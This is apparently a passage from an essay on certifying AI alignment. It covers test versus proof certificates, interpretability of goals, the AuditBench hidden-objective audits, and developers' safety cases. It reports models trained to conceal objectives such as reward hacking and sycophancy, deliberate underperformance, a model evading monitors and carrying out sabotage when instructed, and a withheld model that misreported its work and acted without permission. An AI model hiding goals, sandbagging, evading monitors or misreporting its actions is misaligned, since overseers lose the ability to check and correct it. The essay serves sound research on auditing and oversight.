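| For tested cases | Fewer than 1 in 500,000 encounters like the simulated ones end in a near-collision | Real encounters differ from the simulated ones |
| For a specified domain | At the stated speeds, the rounded system never comes within 500 feet of an intruder that flies straight at the same height | The intruder turns, or the sensors are wrong |
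| For whatever the designers would want | The system does what its designers intend in every encounter | A case arises that nobody described, and the system and its designers disagree about it |

A proof may cover every encounter in a narrow domain, while a statistical test may cover a wider and more realistic range less thoroughly. The proof is therefore not simply a stronger certificate than the test, and an airline or regulator could reasonably want both.

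The third certificate is different because its standard isn't fully written down. A drone's designers might want it to fly within 500 feet of a damaged aircraft to inspect it. A drone that refused would satisfy its specification without doing what its designers wanted. They could rewrite the specification to allow inspections and ask for a new proof, but this would be another certificate of the second kind, covering one more case.

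In a small enough world, the designers can describe and judge every case, so a proof for the specified domain also shows that the system does what they want. An open-ended system will encounter cases they haven't considered, and to be aligned it must act as they intend in those cases too. Passing tests or a proof that the system meets a written specification can't certify this unless somebody also shows that the tests or the specification cover everything the designers would care about.

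## Does looking inside a system make certification possible?

If an inspector knew that a drone was trying to do what its designers want, she would have some reason to trust it in encounters that nobody had described. She can't learn this from ordinary tests, because systems with different goals can behave the same way in every test. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verifying alignment requires information beyond a system's inputs and outputs.

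He points out that a system may behave differently in tests than elsewhere for either of two reasons. It may have adapted to some peculiarity of the tests, or it may behave well in them so that it can pursue something else later. More tests of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, but the two kinds of system would presumably work differently inside.

Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour alone. The result assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, always chooses the best action for its goal, and carries its goal over perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models meet these conditions.

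### Four possible findings

Suppose an inspector opens a robot whose designers want it to be charged. She might find any of the following, and she can test what she finds by altering it.

| What she finds | What happens when she alters it |
|---|---|
| A state that stands for a full battery | She changes "full" to "half full", and the robot leaves the dock at half charge |
| A stored sentence, "the designers want the battery full" | She changes "full" to "empty", and the robot behaves as before |
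| A stored number, 5 | She changes it to 2, and the robot drives to cell 2 |
| No stored goal | She has nothing to alter |

A robot that acts on a state standing for a full battery would probably do something sensible at a dock with no power, because its charge would not be rising. The designers may never have tested that case, so finding that the robot acts on this state adds something to a certificate that passing tests doesn't. But the inspector altered the state only in certain circumstances, and it may not control the robot in others. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar limit in language models. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with the Eiffel Tower.

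The state might also stand for something slightly different, such as the battery gauge reading "full". The inspector would get the same result when she altered the state, unless the gauge was wrong. A robot that could reach its own gauge might then satisfy its goal by tampering with the gauge.

A record of the designers' wishes that has no effect on the robot's behavior adds almost nothing to a certificate. It shows only that if the robot fails, ignorance of those wishes may not be the reason. It could even be a warning, since a system needs such information to deceive anyone. Inspectors will also find it hard to establish that a record has no effect, because the robot may hold a second copy that still guides its behavior when they alter the first. That may be why changing any single layer of GPT-OSS-20B never altered its next step.

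Looking inside a system helps an inspector most directly when she finds the wrong goal there. Once she has read the 5 and seen that it steers the robot, she can predict that the robot will fail if somebody moves the dock. She should refuse to certify that the robot will get charged, but she could still certify that it reaches cell 5.

If she finds no goal, either there isn't one or she has missed it. She can check a goal she has found by altering it, but she has no such check on a failed search, so this result is the hardest to use. The goal might be spread over many parts, stored in a form she doesn't recognise, or active only in circumstances she didn't create. To rule out these possibilities, she would have to account for everything that affects the robot's movements. She could do that for machine C, which has two light sensors and a pair of wheels, but nobody can yet do it for a large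 language model.

Even if she proved that C has no stored goal, she would still have to find out when it gets charged. With a robot that has a goal, she can ask what would serve that goal in a new situation. C has only a mechanism that turns it towards the brighter side, so she must work out when this leads to a working dock. Opening the robot helps here too, because she can see from the mechanism that she should test it with a second lamp, a mirror and a dead beacon. Chalmers grants that explaining a system by its algorithm often predicts its behaviour better than explaining it by its goals. For a system as simple as C, an inspector may lose little by having no goal to find. For a large network with thousands of such mechanisms, she would have to establish the conditions in which each one works and how they interact.

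### Telling a goal from a belief

These findings all depend on the inspector being able to recognise a goal. Chalmers aims to read a system's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain, from its internal workings. His proposed "thought logging" system would keep a running list of them. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a judgment with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, and the goal of making that move.

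Finding out which concepts are active in a network is not enough to certify it. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the complete proposition is not enough. A network's representation of an earthquake may be part of a belief that one has happened or a desire for one to happen, and an inspector needs to know which.

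Probes, the small classifiers that read information out of a network's activations, work best for beliefs. To train a probe to detect whether a network represents a black piece on a particular square, researchers label each example by whether the piece is there. They can't label examples by the network's goals unless they already know those goals. Chalmers sees no obvious way around this problem. Researchers could train a probe on systems they had assigned different goals, but the probe might detect only a record of the assignment, which might have no effect on what the system does.

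Chalmers thinks a theory of what states represent will probably have to consider both the information they carry and how the system uses them. According to one principle about use, a system wants something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. The same action can therefore fit different goals, depending on what the system believes. A robot driving to cell 5 may want to be charged and believe that the dock is there, or it may just want to be in cell 5. If the inspector can find the state that records the dock's position and change it to "cell 1", a robot that wants to be charged will turn round, while one that just wants to be in cell 5 will carry on. This test would show which goal the robot has, but the inspector has to find the belief before she can run it.

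She would also have to think of the right goal to look for, because each probe tests for something researchers chose in advance. *Sparse autoencoders* partly avoid this problem because they learn which features to look for. They are networks that describe another network's activations using a few features from a very large set. In one study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, about 100 of 34 million possible features were active at a time. But most of the features researchers can interpret seem to represent concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than whole propositions. Even a sycophancy feature, which is active when a model flatters people, might reflect a habit of flattering them rather than a goal of doing so.

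A language model's written reasoning is easier to read because it is already in sentences and may state goals outright. But Chalmers notes that it is often wrong about why the model gave its answer, and probably leaves out a lot.

Certification is also harder if what a state represents depends on the system's surroundings, as many philosophers believe. Machine B's 5 stands for a cell because the machine counts cells as it drives along a corridor. In a lift, the same 5 might stand for a floor. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter information about the environment as well as the system. He expects thought logging to take decades, though he thinks partial progress is possible sooner.

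### Searching for hidden objectives

Auditors don't need a complete log of a model's thoughts to look for something harmful. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective, a form of reward hacking, and to conceal it. Four teams that did not know the objective examined the model, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). This showed that such a search can succeed, but one model is too few to show how often. Human teams also can't repeat the test once they know the objective.

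Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models and had an AI agent search for it. The behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing references about AI safety. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, teaching some to imitate unrevealing answers and penalising others for confessing.

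The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always talk to the model it was investigating, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. This tool used another model to write many varied pieces of text, which the model under investigation then continued.

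Tools that examined the models' internals were less useful. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had not been penalised for confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models that had been penalised, they made the investigator slightly worse. A tool that altered activations to make a model more honest reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads.

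Internal evidence can help an investigator find a hidden behaviour, but it doesn't always. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features connected with regulation and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and discovered the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. However, it succeeded 15 times with each of two tools that did not look inside the model. In another case, a model cheated on programming tests, and the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator still didn't think of the right explanation.

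At these rates, a clean search establishes little. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this sort, and that her search never raises a false alarm. If the search finds such behaviours 51.3 per cent of the time, the average across tools for the easiest group, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 11 per cent. If it finds them 22.2 per cent of the time, the average for the hardest group, the chance falls only to about 16 per cent. In practice she would be worse off, because she would have ten guesses without being told which, if any, was correct.

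More capable investigators will probably do better than Claude Haiku 4.5. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, because the narrow training used to plant them changes only a small part of a model. Their benchmark also tests whether an investigator can name a behaviour, which is easier than showing that a goal causes it.

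Auditors sometimes need to look inside a system. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a similar game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in 2025, in which some models deliberately underperformed. Auditors who could only question the models failed to identify them.

### What developers attest to

As of late 2026, developers do not offer certificates of alignment. The nearest thing is a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use them. A safety case can combine many kinds of evidence and can rely on containing the system as well as on its good behaviour.

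On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover training but not deployment. They recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds at which training must stop.

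OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But its written reasoning was harder to monitor. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage.

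These results make it harder to interpret the fall in flags. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 10 tasks out of 1,000 and a monitor catches 8 of them. If Astra also misbehaves in 10 but reveals less, so that the monitor catches only 4, the number of flags halves with no improvement in behaviour. There is no evidence that this happened. The evasion occurred mostly when OpenAI asked for it, and Astra was also more likely to stay within its authority in other tests. But an auditor would need to know how much the flags depended on what Astra wrote. OpenAI said the findings reinforced the need for ways to audit models in addition to reading their reasoning.

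Changes in design could make this need more urgent. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their calculations through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that their main worry was that other companies would follow this example and take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

OpenAI uses some evidence from inside its models to raise alarms. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's activations at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which also examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If a likely violation of a critical security boundary reaches the company's staff, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show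 within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Such a system can be useful even if it is often wrong, but an inspector who certifies a model because no alarm was raised needs to know how often the system misses a problem.

Poor behaviour was enough for OpenAI to stop a release without having to find a hidden goal. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in alignment tests. The model was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

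OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also says that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on restricting what models can reach. A safety case built this way is an argument that the whole arrangement is acceptably safe even if the model isn't aligned.

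Companies may eventually have to meet a common standard. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary dated 1 December, reports that OpenAI wants the first shared check to concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how a company would show it had met it.

### Is internal evidence necessary, and is it good enough?

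Whether a certificate needs internal evidence depends on what it certifies. The tests and proofs about collision-avoidance networks did not require anyone to identify a goal. The argument for identifying a system's goals is strongest when the certificate is for alignment.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem doesn't show that an inspector who looks inside two systems could tell them apart when tests can't. But a network's weights determine how it responds to any input, so they contain the information that the test results lack, even if she can't interpret it. Better methods could allow her to.

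The opposing view is that these methods are too unreliable to support a certificate. Unreliability alone doesn't rule out certification, since doctors also use imperfect tests. But doctors know roughly how often a test misses a disease, because they can check its results against patients whose condition they have established in another way. Auditors can do this with planted behaviours, but they have no set of models whose accidental goals have been independently established, so a miss rate from *AuditBench* may not apply to the model they want to certify.

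This problem matters much less when an inspector finds a wrong goal than when she tries to rule one out. She can confirm that a goal is wrong by altering it and then constructing a case in which it leads to failure, after which it hardly matters how unreliable the original method was. If she finds the right goal, altering it supports her claim in the circumstances she tested, but she must still show that no other goal takes over elsewhere. Internal evidence is therefore already good enough to refuse a certificate or narrow its conditions, but not yet good enough to grant one for alignment.

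Developers could also make this evidence worthless by training against it. If they adjust a model until its activations no longer set off a detector, the model may have lost the bad goal or may just represent it in a form that the detector misses. The guidelines that OpenAI published in September address a similar risk in written reasoning by recommending that the automated graders used in training not see a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors. The same precaution would make sense for activations. A certificate that relies on activations should state whether the developers used the detector in training.
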